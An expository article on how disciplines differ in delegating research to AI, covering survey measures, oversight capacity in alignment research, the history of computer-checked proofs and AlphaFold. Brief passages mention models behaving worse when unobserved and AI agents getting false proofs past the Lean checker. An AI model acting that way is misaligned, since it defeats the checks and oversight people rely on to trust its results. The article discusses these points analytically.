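# How scientific communities differ in their willingness to hand research over to AI

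## What it means to hand research over, and how willingness is measured

Researchers in different disciplines differ in how much work they will hand over to artificial intelligence (AI). An economist may let a program run a whole statistical analysis and report the results, while a mathematician may accept a proof from the same program and still feel that the real work remains to be done. The disagreement is older than chatbots. Mathematicians were already arguing over computer proofs in the 1970s, and since 1994 biologists have run contests for programs that predict protein shapes. Since about 2023, the disagreement has mostly concerned large language models and agents. Large language models are programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language. Agents are language models that can run code, search the web and work through many steps without waiting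 for a person.

People hand over individual tasks to AI, and hardly anybody hands over research as a whole. Two invented scientists make these tasks easier to picture. One is a biologist who studies drought in wheat, and the other is a mathematician who studies networks, which are sets of points with links between them.

| Task | The biologist | The mathematician |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Why does one strain of wheat survive drought? | Which networks have a route that visits every point exactly once? |
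| Reading the literature | Finds out which genes other teams have tied to drought | Finds out which cases someone has already settled |
| Proposing an idea | Guesses that one gene makes the roots grow deeper | Guesses that enough links at every point will guarantee a route |
| Gathering data or proving | Grows 200 plants, half of them dry, and measures and compares their genes' activity | Writes a proof |
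| Checking | Repeats the experiment with the gene switched off | Goes through the proof looking for gaps |
| Interpreting | Decides whether deep roots explain survival or merely go along with it | Works out why the argument succeeds and what else it might settle |
| Writing up | Drafts the paper | Drafts the paper |
| Refereeing | Judges another plant scientist's paper for a journal | Judges another mathematician's paper for a journal |

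Other writers divide the work differently. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a review of systems built to do science on their own, uses five stages: ideation, execution, analysis, writing and review. The exact number matters little, but it helps to keep checking separate from the rest, since a scientist who gladly hands over data collection may still refuse to hand over checking.

### Assistance and delegation

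AI assists a scientist when it helps with a task she still does herself, but she delegates the task when she lets the system carry it out and uses the result.

Researchers delegate work to a model when they have it do part of the research and rely on the result, rather than asking for help while doing that part themselves. Suppose a biologist has gene measurements from 200 plants. If she writes the statistical analysis herself and asks the model why her script keeps crashing, the model is assisting her. If she uploads the measurements, asks which genes behave differently in the dry plants, and puts the 31 genes it returns into her paper, she has delegated the analysis. Similarly, a mathematician who needs a lemma, a small result on the way to his main one, gets assistance if he asks whether anyone has proved something similar and then proves the lemma himself. He delegates the proving if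 he asks for a proof and builds his next ten pages on it.

A task is still delegated if a person checks the result. The biologist can rerun the analysis and the mathematician can read the proof line by line, but the model did the task. The questionnaire in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how agents fail their users, likewise defines delegation as giving an agent the authority to complete a task on your behalf, even if you monitor and review its work. A person can also check a result without understanding it. The mathematician may confirm every line without knowing why the lemma is true, in which case he can use it but will struggle to explain or extend it.

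Some definitions are stricter. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), delegation includes transferring responsibility and accountability along with the task. That fits science badly, because the journal will still hold the biologist responsible if the 31 genes turn out to be wrong. The research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists about AI agents, and its *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* starts from the premise that scientists remain responsible for how a delegated task gets done. On this view, handing over more work means having more to verify.

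Researchers can also hand over more or less of their work to AI. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) describes a scale that runs from AI giving bounded help, to AI doing substantial parts of the work while people keep the authority to verify and accept it, to AI running the research by itself. In the most hands-off arrangement recommended by *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, the researcher writes a plan and the agent moves from one experiment to the next without asking, then delivers a report. The highest level of delegation described in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) is a system that picks its own problems.

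*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), an essay on social science, argues that the line between work to delegate to AI and work to keep runs through every stage of research, because each stage has some work that a person can spell out as rules and some that needs judgement. If so, a summary such as "biologists delegate analysis but not ideas" would be too coarse. Scientists' use of ChatGPT supports this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on an OpenAI plan for academics. According to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an account of the study in the Chinese trade publication 智东西, about 36% of the messages about research ideas asked the model to refine an idea the scientist already had, and about 23% asked it to propose a question to study. Refining an idea is assistance, while proposing a question looks much more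 like delegation, yet most surveys would count both as "using AI for ideas".

### Four measures of willingness

Willingness here means readiness to delegate a given task. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers use stand-ins, and they have mainly used four.

The simplest way to measure willingness is to ask people what they are comfortable with. In *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, Angelini and Lyrvall (2026) analysed a survey by the journal *Nature* that asked 3,785 PhD students this about five tasks separately. About half were comfortable using AI to summarise papers, but under a third were comfortable using it to write one. Students who said they were uncomfortable may have thought the use improper, never tried the tool, or tried it and found mistakes. Angelini and Lyrvall concede that they cannot separate these reasons with their data. The survey question also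 did not distinguish between getting help with a task and handing it over.

A second measure is how much people use AI, either by their own account or according to AI companies' records. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) drew on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, and Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) on 207,000 research sessions with its model Claude. Such records do not depend on people's memory or their wish to look modern, but they do not show what happens outside the chat. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests. In the other two thirds, they may have trusted the answer, checked it by hand or thrown it away. Heavy use of AI for a task also does not necessarily mean that scientists think the task is important. Data analysis took up 33.7% of the Claude sessions,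 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), but the scientists whom Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to results.

The third measure is which AI ideas scientists say they would pursue. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, took 121,640 preprints (papers posted before journal review), extracted the puzzle each one addressed, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses without seeing the authors' own. They then sent each author who took part five of these hypotheses to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue. This design measures a scientist's opinion of an idea separately from readiness to act on it. The distinction matters because senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI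 hypotheses, however highly they rated them. Still, scientists can say they would pursue an idea without committing to the work, which may take two years. The measure also covers only one row of the table above, since a biologist can take her hypothesis from a model and do everything else herself.

The rules that journals and learned societies set are a final measure of willingness. Angelini and Lyrvall note that major publishers treat AI differently depending on whether a scientist uses it to conduct research, to prepare a manuscript or to evaluate someone else's. Experts told *Nature* that most journals let authors use AI if they declare it, while many restrict or forbid it in refereeing (relayed by 许, 2026, in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). Such rules show what a community officially accepts, but they may differ from what its members think, since a few editors or officers usually write them.

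### How the measures come apart

A person may use a tool she dislikes because her competitors use it, or approve of one she never touches because her employer forbids it or nobody has shown her how. The *Nature* survey contains a rough illustration. Angelini and Lyrvall sorted about a third of the students into a group that was broadly uncomfortable with AI across all five tasks. Yet only 16% of the students said they never used AI in their PhD research. So, unless the sorting is badly off, something like one student in six belonged to the uncomfortable group and used AI anyway. (Some of them may have used it for work the five questions left out, such as fixing code.)

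Behaviour also differs from the rules. More than a quarter of the scientists in the OpenAI study used AI to assess manuscripts, 许 reports, though some may have been refereeing for journals that allow it. Even where AI use is legitimate, disclosure is often incomplete. An Oxford University Press survey found that nearly half of journal authors do not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026). A discipline could therefore look strict if judged by its rules, wary if judged by how comfortable its members say they are with AI, and enthusiastic if judged by records of their AI use in the same year.

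### Three traps in comparing disciplines

People who answer surveys about AI tend to be interested in it. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports on 1,260 social scientists who signed up for a study that offered them Claude accounts. The scientists in the OpenAI study had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan. This self-selection inflates the totals, and it can also distort comparisons between disciplines if it is stronger in some than in others. For example, if only the most enthusiastic tenth of historians reply, but a fairly typical half of economists do, the historians will look more enthusiastic than they are.

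Some studies have better evidence that their respondents are representative. According to 190researchblog, in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*, Marina Chugunova and colleagues invited every employee of two German research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, in June 2024 and got 6,215 complete responses from researchers that were broadly representative of the two. Bao and colleagues compared the scientists who answered with those who did not and found no systematic observable differences. But such checks can't fully show how the people who didn't answer feel about AI, which is what we would most like to know about them.

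Differences in question wording can also look like differences between disciplines. Anthropic asked the social scientists in its survey whether they had ever used generative AI to aid their research, and 81% said yes. When it asked the same people in the same weeks whether they used a coding agent, which writes and runs analysis code, more than once a week, 20% said yes. If one team had asked sociologists the first question and another had asked chemists the second, the gap would have looked like a difference between sociology and chemistry. The German survey covered AI tools of every kind, including those that generate no text. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) asks people to rate their comfort with AI in research workflows generally, then uses follow-up questions to find out what they object to or when they accept it. The rating alone therefore cannot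 be compared with the task-by-task answers in the *Nature* survey. Some questions also make little sense outside the discipline that inspired them; few mathematicians, for example, design experiments. Bao and colleagues left out the main preprint server for mathematics and computing, partly because work there seldom involves testing a hypothesis, so their results do not cover two of the disciplines where AI has gone furthest.

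Surveys run at different times are also hard to compare, because AI systems sometimes improve so much within a few months that earlier answers describe a different product. Anthropic ran its survey in February and March 2026, about two months after coding agents had suddenly become widely discussed. Comparing those answers with the German ones from June 2024 means comparing two generations of software as well as two groups of people. Publication dates don't reliably show when people were surveyed. Angelini and Lyrvall's paper dates from August 2026, but the students answered in May and June 2025.

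The safest comparisons between disciplines are within a single survey, where every discipline got the same questions in the same weeks. This deals with differences in timing and mostly with differences in wording, but not with self-selection.

### Alignment research and the need for someone to judge

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Researchers might test whether a model behaves worse when it appears to be unobserved, or try a training method meant to stop it from flattering people. The work divides into the same eight tasks as wheat genetics, and researchers can delegate them in the same way. Automated alignment research is alignment research in which AI systems do most of the work of proposing, running and interpreting studies.

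Willingness to delegate matters more in alignment research than in most fields. If the biologist's 31 genes are wrong, other laboratories will probably find out when they try to build on them. If an alignment study wrongly concludes that a model is safe, the developer may release the model because of it, and the AI system that ran the study may have the same fault it was supposed to detect. So people have to be able to judge the results. Their oversight capacity is the amount of AI-produced research that qualified people can check and understand in a given time, and there are signs that the equivalent in ordinary science is already under strain. Scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that the backlog of untested hypotheses was growing and that verifying AI output took substantial time. In the survey that accompanied the OpenAI study, the most commonly named difficulty was the time needed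 to check and correct output, which 45.4% named. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap from researchers who build automated laboratories, identifies the gap between what AI systems can propose and what people can trust as the main limit on autonomous science today, ahead of the systems' raw ability.

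## Computer proofs in mathematics, 1976 to 2025

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, two mathematicians at the University of Illinois, proved the four colour theorem using a computer for a large part of the work. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border always differ. Countries that touch only at a point may share a colour. Mathematicians had wanted a proof since 1852, but many were disappointed with this one.

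### How the four colour proof works

Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces the strategy to Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published a faulty proof in 1879. If the four-colour theorem were false, some maps would need five colours, and at least one of these would have the fewest countries. The strategy is to show that such a smallest map cannot exist.

Removing a country with only three neighbours from the smallest map that needs five colours leaves a smaller map, so four colours are enough for the rest. The three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one free for the missing country. The whole map therefore needs only four colours, so the smallest five-colour map can't contain such a country. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if they can always extend a four-colouring of the rest of the map to it, perhaps after swapping some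 colours. They call a set of arrangements unavoidable if every map must contain at least one of them. An unavoidable set of reducible arrangements proves the four-colour theorem, because the smallest five-colour map would have to contain one of them but can't.

Kempe's set consisted of countries with two, three, four and five neighbours. His argument about five neighbours was wrong, but nobody showed this for eleven years. Later mathematicians replaced that case with larger arrangements, called configurations, which took much more work. In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four five-sided countries is reducible. Six countries surround the diamond, and there are 31 essentially different ways to colour them. Sixteen extend to the diamond directly, and the other fifteen do after swapping some colours. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 such colourings.

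Mathematicians also need a way to show that a set is unavoidable. Heinrich Heesch, a German mathematician, invented one that treats countries as if they carried electric charge. Mathematicians need only consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each meeting point. A country with *k* borders gets a charge of 6 − *k*, so a five-sided country has a charge of 1, a six-sided one 0 and a seven-sided one −1. Euler's formula implies that the charges on the whole map always add up to 12. The mathematician then moves charge between countries by fixed rules that keep the total the same. If any map containing none of the configurations in the set would end up with no positive charge anywhere, its total could not be 12, so no such map exists and the set is unavoidable.

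Appel and Haken devised 487 of these rules and applied them by hand to about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries. The computer tested whether the resulting configurations were reducible. The first version had 1,936 configurations, and the published one had 1,482 after the two men removed unnecessary ones. The project used about 1,200 hours of computer time. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for a single difficult configuration by hand would take a person working 40 hours a week about five years.

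The half of the proof done by hand was arguably less reliable than the computer's half. Laurel Appel, one of the children the two men recruited to help, checked 700 pages of it and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typos. In the 1990s, four mathematicians tried to verify the proof and gave up after a week. They worried most about the moving of charges by hand, which nobody had independently checked in full. Instead, they announced a simpler proof in *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1996). The new proof needed 633 configurations and 32 rules, and they gave both halves to the computer because they considered computers more reliable than people for arguments of this length.

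Most of the early discomfort, however, was about the use of a computer. When Haken presented the proof in Toronto in August 1976, one observer who had expected a great ovation heard only polite applause. One mathematician after another expressed unease about the computer, and some seemed to hope that the printouts contained an error. The head of one mathematics department refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He said that no first-rate mathematician would now look for a decent proof, because the two had settled the problem by "totally inappropriate means". That complaint only makes sense if their proof was correct. Ian Stewart objected that the proof did not explain why the theorem is true and made the answer look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". Haken seems to have been untroubled. Lipton (2009), in *the four color theorem*, recalls that when Haken was asked what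 type of computer they had used, he answered that it was blue. According to Lipton, Haken was a former Siemens engineer and treated the problem more like an engineering project than a delicate proof.

### Tymoczko's argument and the replies

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four colour proof had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

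1. Traditionally, a proof convinces people, they can survey it (go through it for themselves), and it is possible in principle to write it out in a formal language.
2. The four colour proof convinces people and one could formalise it, but nobody can survey it, because checking the machine's calculations would take more than a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians accept those calculations because they trust the computer, and their trust rests on empirical evidence, like a chemist's trust in an instrument. The computer has therefore brought experiments into mathematics.
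4. So the four colour theorem is the first mathematical proposition that people know *a posteriori*, meaning partly from experience, and the concept of proof has to change to make room for it.

If Tymoczko was right, mathematicians would have to stop believing that they know every theorem by reasoning alone and that their results are more certain than any in natural science.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. He held that an argument too complex for him to follow is still a proof in the ordinary sense if a good mathematician produces it, and that the same is true if a computer does. In his view, a possible hidden mistake casts doubt on whether the proof is correct but does not make it a new kind of proof.

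Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker thought that Tymoczko was right about the empirical element but wrong to think it was new, since all calculation has one, whether a person or a machine does it. Ted Swart, who had been working on the four colour problem himself, pointed out that mathematicians had long proved theorems by listing and checking every case, and that the number of cases ranges from few enough to check in one's head to too many to check without a computer. He also noted that computers, unlike people, don't get tired. In 2008, the logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only *a posteriori*, but he denied that this makes it less trustworthy. In his view, a computer's report that it has found a proof may deserve more trust than a person's.

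Detlefsen and Luker seem to raise the strongest objection to Tymoczko: a mathematician who cites a theorem without having read its proof also relies on evidence that somebody did the job properly. Paulson (2023) makes much the same point in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, arguing that mathematicians already have to trust tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, so they might as well trust some software. But this only answers the worry about certainty. Secco and Pereira observe that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes for checking every step and sometimes for taking in the proof as a whole. Tymoczko admitted that a complete printout of the calculations would be of little use to mathematicians, so being unable to see the steps was not their only difficulty.

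### Proof as a social process, and understanding as its aim

Computer scientists gave a different account of what was missing. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that formal proofs that computer programs are correct would never inspire the confidence that mathematical proofs do. To make the comparison, it described how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician who has found a proof first tells colleagues. If they find it believable, she writes it up, referees read it and a journal publishes it. Readers then put it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other areas. After enough of this, the community regards the theorem as true. On this view, a proof is a message to other mathematicians, who catch its errors.

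De Millo and colleagues describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's, although at least one had to be wrong. A third group then produced a proof that supported the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider its own. De Millo and colleagues conclude that a proof alone does little to raise confidence in a theorem. They thought formal verifications of programs did even less, because nobody can read them, discuss them or reuse their ideas, so people can only believe them blindly or not at all.

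Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, answered them in a letter to the editor of the same journal. He thought they had made excellent observations but had set up a false choice between ignoring verification and naively believing in it. He had a point, because a program can find errors in a proof that nobody wants to read, and people can still discuss the parts they do want to read.

The best-known statement of what people want from a proof is in the mathematician William Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. Thurston thought that the controversy over Appel and Haken showed "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true or the proof correct. This fits the complaints of Stewart and the department head, but not the suspicions of the people in Toronto who thought the printouts might contain an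 error. It also explains why a more reliable computer would not have satisfied everybody. Mathematicians had delegated the checking of cases and got a correct answer, but it gave them little they could use elsewhere.

In 1999, the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could tell mathematicians whether any statement was true (recounted in Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026, *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*). Rav thought the oracle would end mathematics, because people invent its methods and concepts while searching for proofs.

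Two of the three computer scientists restated their case in November 2026, after OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by AI. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that an unreadable proof checked by a machine conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified, and that it "fails to function as a proof at all". They challenge AI developers to choose one theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can explain it and take questions. This is a reasonable test of whether anybody understands the result, but their stronger claim, that an unread proof is not a proof, is harder to accept. They allow that mathematicians might extract a new idea from one of these manuscripts, and it would be odd if the argument became a proof only when somebody did so.

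### The Kepler conjecture

Referees were able to check Appel and Haken's proof, but not the next famous computer proof, which Thomas Hales announced in 1998. It concerned Johannes Kepler's guess in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. Like Appel and Haken, Hales had reduced an infinite problem to a finite number of cases and used a computer to deal with them.

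According to Science, twelve referees worked on the paper for four years and then gave up. They told the editor they were "99 percent" certain it was correct but could not vouch for the long computer calculations. The editor published the paper with a disclaimer, an unprecedented step.

Hales responded by delegating the checking to computers as well. He set out to write the entire proof, including the calculations, in a language that a program could check line by line. He and some twenty collaborators finished in 2014, using two such programs, HOL Light and Isabelle. This settled whether the proof was correct, which the referees had left open.

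### What a proof assistant checks

Programs of this kind are called proof assistants. The best known today is Lean. A mathematician writes definitions, a statement and a proof in the program's formal language, and a fairly small part of the program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The mathematician can't skip steps by writing "clearly" or "by a standard argument". Tanya Klowden and the mathematician Terence Tao estimate in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026) that translating an ordinary proof into a formal language typically takes five to ten times as long as writing it did. They also describe efforts to let AI do the translating.

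The four colour theorem was an early test of computer proofs. In his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that a more convincing and intelligible proof would need more use of the computer, not less. He wanted a single run of a program, together with a proof that the theorem is true if the program outputs yes. Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, did something very similar with the proof assistant Coq. As he describes in *Formal Proof*, he wrote a procedure that tests whether a configuration is reducible, then proved once that whenever it returns "true", the configuration is reducible. Coq could then run the procedure, which made a proof with 20 million cases almost as trivial as checking that 2 + 2 = 4.

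Gonthier began in 2000 by verifying only part of the computer code in the simpler proof of the 1990s. He succeeded, but then wondered whether he had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do, so he formalised the whole theorem. He finished in 2005 with a proof of some 60,000 lines. It also contained new mathematics. Because he had to spell out every step, he looked for every symmetry and shortcut he could find, and he arrived at what seemed to be a new definition of a planar map. He regards this as perhaps the most promising side of formal proof, since it forces people to understand why an argument works. De Millo and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about what formal proofs could offer human readers, at least when humans write the proofs.

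### What it cannot check

A proof assistant cannot check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which says that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians who state it this way take the natural numbers to start at 1. If a careless translation lets them start at 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and the program will certify a proof, valid at every step, that Fermat's last theorem is false. A person has to check the definitions to catch the error.

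With harder concepts, even experts may not know in advance what to look for. DeMillo and Lipton give the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, by which the number of corners minus edges plus faces is always 2. Euler had a particular sort of solid in mind but lacked the concepts to define it. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians needed about another hundred years to find a definition that excluded such cases. DeMillo and Lipton infer that machine checking will fail because of definitions whenever a theorem is really interesting, and that provers will always report failure. Gonthier's success and the 162 manuscripts in OpenAI's release that Lean verified count against that prediction. There is a real danger of proving the wrong statement, but a person can usually read a statement and its definitions much faster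 than a 60,000-line proof.

The kernel may also contain mistakes. DeMillo and Lipton report that AI agents found several ways to get false proofs past Lean in 2026. By their account, Lean and an independent checking program both accepted a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. If so, a second checker is not always enough. Still, programmers who find such a bug can fix it and rerun all the old proofs, which is not possible with a human referee.

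A program that checks whether a proof is correct does not judge whether it is good. Klowden and Tao write that experienced mathematicians sense an argument's "smell" before they have checked its steps. A clear strategy is part of a good smell, and it makes people more likely to be able to repair small errors. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, describes several proofs that turned out to be flawed but survived because their strategy was robust. An AI system trained only for formal correctness might produce what Klowden and Tao call "odorless" proofs, which pass every test but from which readers learn very little.

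Many philosophers hold that an ordinary proof is correct if, with enough work, someone could turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson argue that this kind of correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do what mathematicians need it to do. Kempe's 1879 proof would be a good example, because it was wrong but introduced unavoidable sets and the swapping of colours, which Appel and Haken relied on a century later.

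### Accepting machines as checkers

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed Appel, Haken and others for his research on computer proof. His history *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) includes a story from Appel, which Secco and Pereira retell, about a talk that Haken's son gave at Berkeley in 1977. Listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty felt the same about a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations. The story is one person's recollection of a single audience, but it suggests that trust in machines depended partly on what people had grown up with. That would help explain why acceptance grew without anyone refuting Tymoczko to general satisfaction.

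According to Klowden and Tao, mathematicians who published computer proofs also learned to provide code that others could run, to separate the calculations from the conceptual argument and to include extra data for sanity checks. These practices brought mathematics closer to the natural sciences, where a well-designed experiment is an acceptable source of truth. Other scholars have looked beyond trust. In a 2024 essay, Rodrigo Ochigame asked how automation might change who does mathematical work and who gets credit for it. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, the historian Michael Barany says he has concluded from his research that mathematicians' conversations about their values can affect the field as much as their conversations about theories.

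In December 2020 Peter Scholze, who had won the Fields Medal two years earlier, publicly challenged people to formalise a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, so that a computer could check it. The theorem belonged to a new theory meant to apply algebraic methods to the real numbers, and Scholze thought it might be his most important. The proof was so intricate that he still had slight doubts about it, and he suspected that nobody else had gone through the details. He called the project the Liquid Tensor Experiment. A group led by Johan Commelin verified the hardest part in Lean within about six months and finished the whole theorem in July 2022. Scholze said that he had learned something about why his proof worked.

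The Liquid Tensor Experiment delegated very little except checking. Scholze and Clausen had found the proof, and people wrote the Lean version, often after asking Scholze what he meant. Hales's project had divided the work in a similar way. Both men wanted a machine to check whether they were right and did not expect it to supply the ideas. Scholze still held this view in 2026, when he endorsed a declaration on AI and mathematics. He said that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding, and that he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI and generally avoids reading text written by it.

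## Protein structure prediction, 1994 to 2026

Structural biologists, who study the shapes of proteins, have divided the work the opposite way from Hales and Scholze. A program proposes a shape, and people check it by experiment. AlphaFold 2, which Google's AI company DeepMind revealed in 2020, made this normal. Because it does one well-defined task and biologists record many of their results in public databases, economists can measure what happened after its release in unusual detail.

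### From a chain to a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which affects what the protein can do and which drugs will stick to it. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, from DNA, but finding the shape used to require an experiment. In the most common method, X-ray crystallography, researchers grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and work out the positions of the atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, estimate that finding one shape this way takes months to years and costs around $100,000 or more. After five decades of experiments, researchers had published the shapes of about 130,000 different proteins, while databases held the sequences of hundreds of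 millions.

A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, so many that a program testing ten trillion a second would need longer than the age of the universe to try them all. Successful programs narrow the search by using evidence from evolution. Suppose two amino acids sit far apart on the chain but touch in the folded protein. If one mutates, the protein may stop working unless the other changes to fit, so the two tend to change together across related proteins in many species. Finding enough of these pairs reveals roughly which parts of the chain lie close together, which rules out most shapes.

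### A contest with secret answers

Since 1994, prediction researchers have tested their programs every two years in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), written by the organisers, describes the procedure. The organisers ask experimentalists for proteins whose shapes the experimentalists are about to solve, or have just solved but not published, and give the contestants only the sequences. Teams usually have three weeks to send in predictions, and fully automatic programs have 72 hours. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures. Because the test is blind, nobody can adjust a method until it gives the known answer. In 2020, 97 research groups sent in more than 67,000 predictions.

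The main score runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the experimental one and measure how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its experimental position. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains that they calculate the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions, then average the four. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom. A prediction with 60% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores about 84.

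Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who builds prediction programs, gives a rough guide to these scores in his essay *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random guesses get about 20, a prediction with the right general shape gets about 50, and scores above 90 require the small details to be right. Nobody expects 100, because the experiments contain errors too. The organisers had estimated from earlier rounds that programs could reach at most about 90.

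### AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

Progress was slow for most of the contest's history. According to Hill and Stein, the winning team's average score rarely exceeded 40 through 2016. It rose to nearly 60 in 2018, when DeepMind entered the first AlphaFold, and to nearly 90 in 2020 with AlphaFold 2. The early scores seem to be mainly for hard targets, because programs already did well on proteins with a close relative of known shape.

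AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4, and it did almost as well on hard targets as on easy ones. It scored above 90, the level the organisers considered competitive with experiment, on about two thirds of the 96 targets. Another group did better on only four targets. *Protein Structure Prediction*, a review of the field, compares the leading groups on a different measure of similarity, which runs from 0 to 1. AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.91 and the runner-up, David Baker's group, averaged 0.74. On proteins with no known relatives, the gap was wider, 0.84 to 0.61. The other groups had also improved a good deal since 2018.

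The first AlphaFold predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids, and a separate procedure then looked for a shape that fitted them. AlQuraishi had to reconstruct AlphaFold 2's method from a talk that gave very little detail. As he understood it, the program used its current estimate of the distances to select which related sequences to use next, used those to improve the estimate, and repeated this many times. A further stage then adjusted the atoms in three dimensions.

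Some of the remaining disagreements between AlphaFold 2's predictions and experiment may have been due to the experiments. For one target with a very low score, Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the best predictions fitted the raw experimental data better than the published experimental structure did. In seven other cases, an assessor examined 105 amino acids where the best predictions differed from experiment. Of these, 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which had probably pushed them out of their natural position. The contest had treated experimental structures as correct for 26 years, but AlphaFold 2 was now accurate enough to cast doubt on a few of them.

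### A score for each part of a prediction

In July 2021 DeepMind released the program's code and a free database of 365,000 predicted structures, including almost every human protein. A year later the database held over 200 million. It excludes viral proteins for safety reasons.

AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how accurately it has placed that part of the chain. Structural biologists usually consider scores of 70 or more good enough to work with and scores of 90 or more very reliable. A biologist might rely on the core of a protein, where the scores are around 95, and ignore a loop on its surface with scores around 40. Several teams have tested the scores on proteins that AlphaFold had not trained on and found that the scores closely match its actual accuracy.

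Even predictions that AlphaFold rates with very high confidence can be wrong. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions directly with maps of where a protein's electrons are, calculated from X-ray data. Many predictions matched the maps remarkably well. In the parts with very high confidence, the typical error was 0.6 ångströms, but about 10% of the amino acids were more than 2 ångströms out. Both figures were about twice those for two crystal structures of the same protein in differently packed crystals. An error of 2 ångströms hardly matters for identifying a protein's family, but it can ruin the design of a drug, which AlQuraishi says requires an accuracy of about 1 ångström in the pocket where the drug binds.

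AlphaFold 2 also does not account for drugs or other molecules attached to the protein, chemical changes to it, or its surroundings. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore recommend treating predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses and confirming the details by experiment, especially where the protein interacts with something the prediction leaves out.

### How three groups reacted

Prediction researchers had the most to lose. AlQuraishi's earlier essay, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), describes "existential angst" among them after the first AlphaFold won. He wrote that they had bet their careers on making crystallographers obsolete and now worried about becoming obsolete themselves. Many first feared that DeepMind had had a brilliant insight, then felt relieved that its ideas were close to their own, and then attributed its success to Google's money. AlQuraishi called the result an indictment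 of academic science. About ten people at DeepMind had beaten dozens of groups, which tended to guard their discoveries for the two years between contests.

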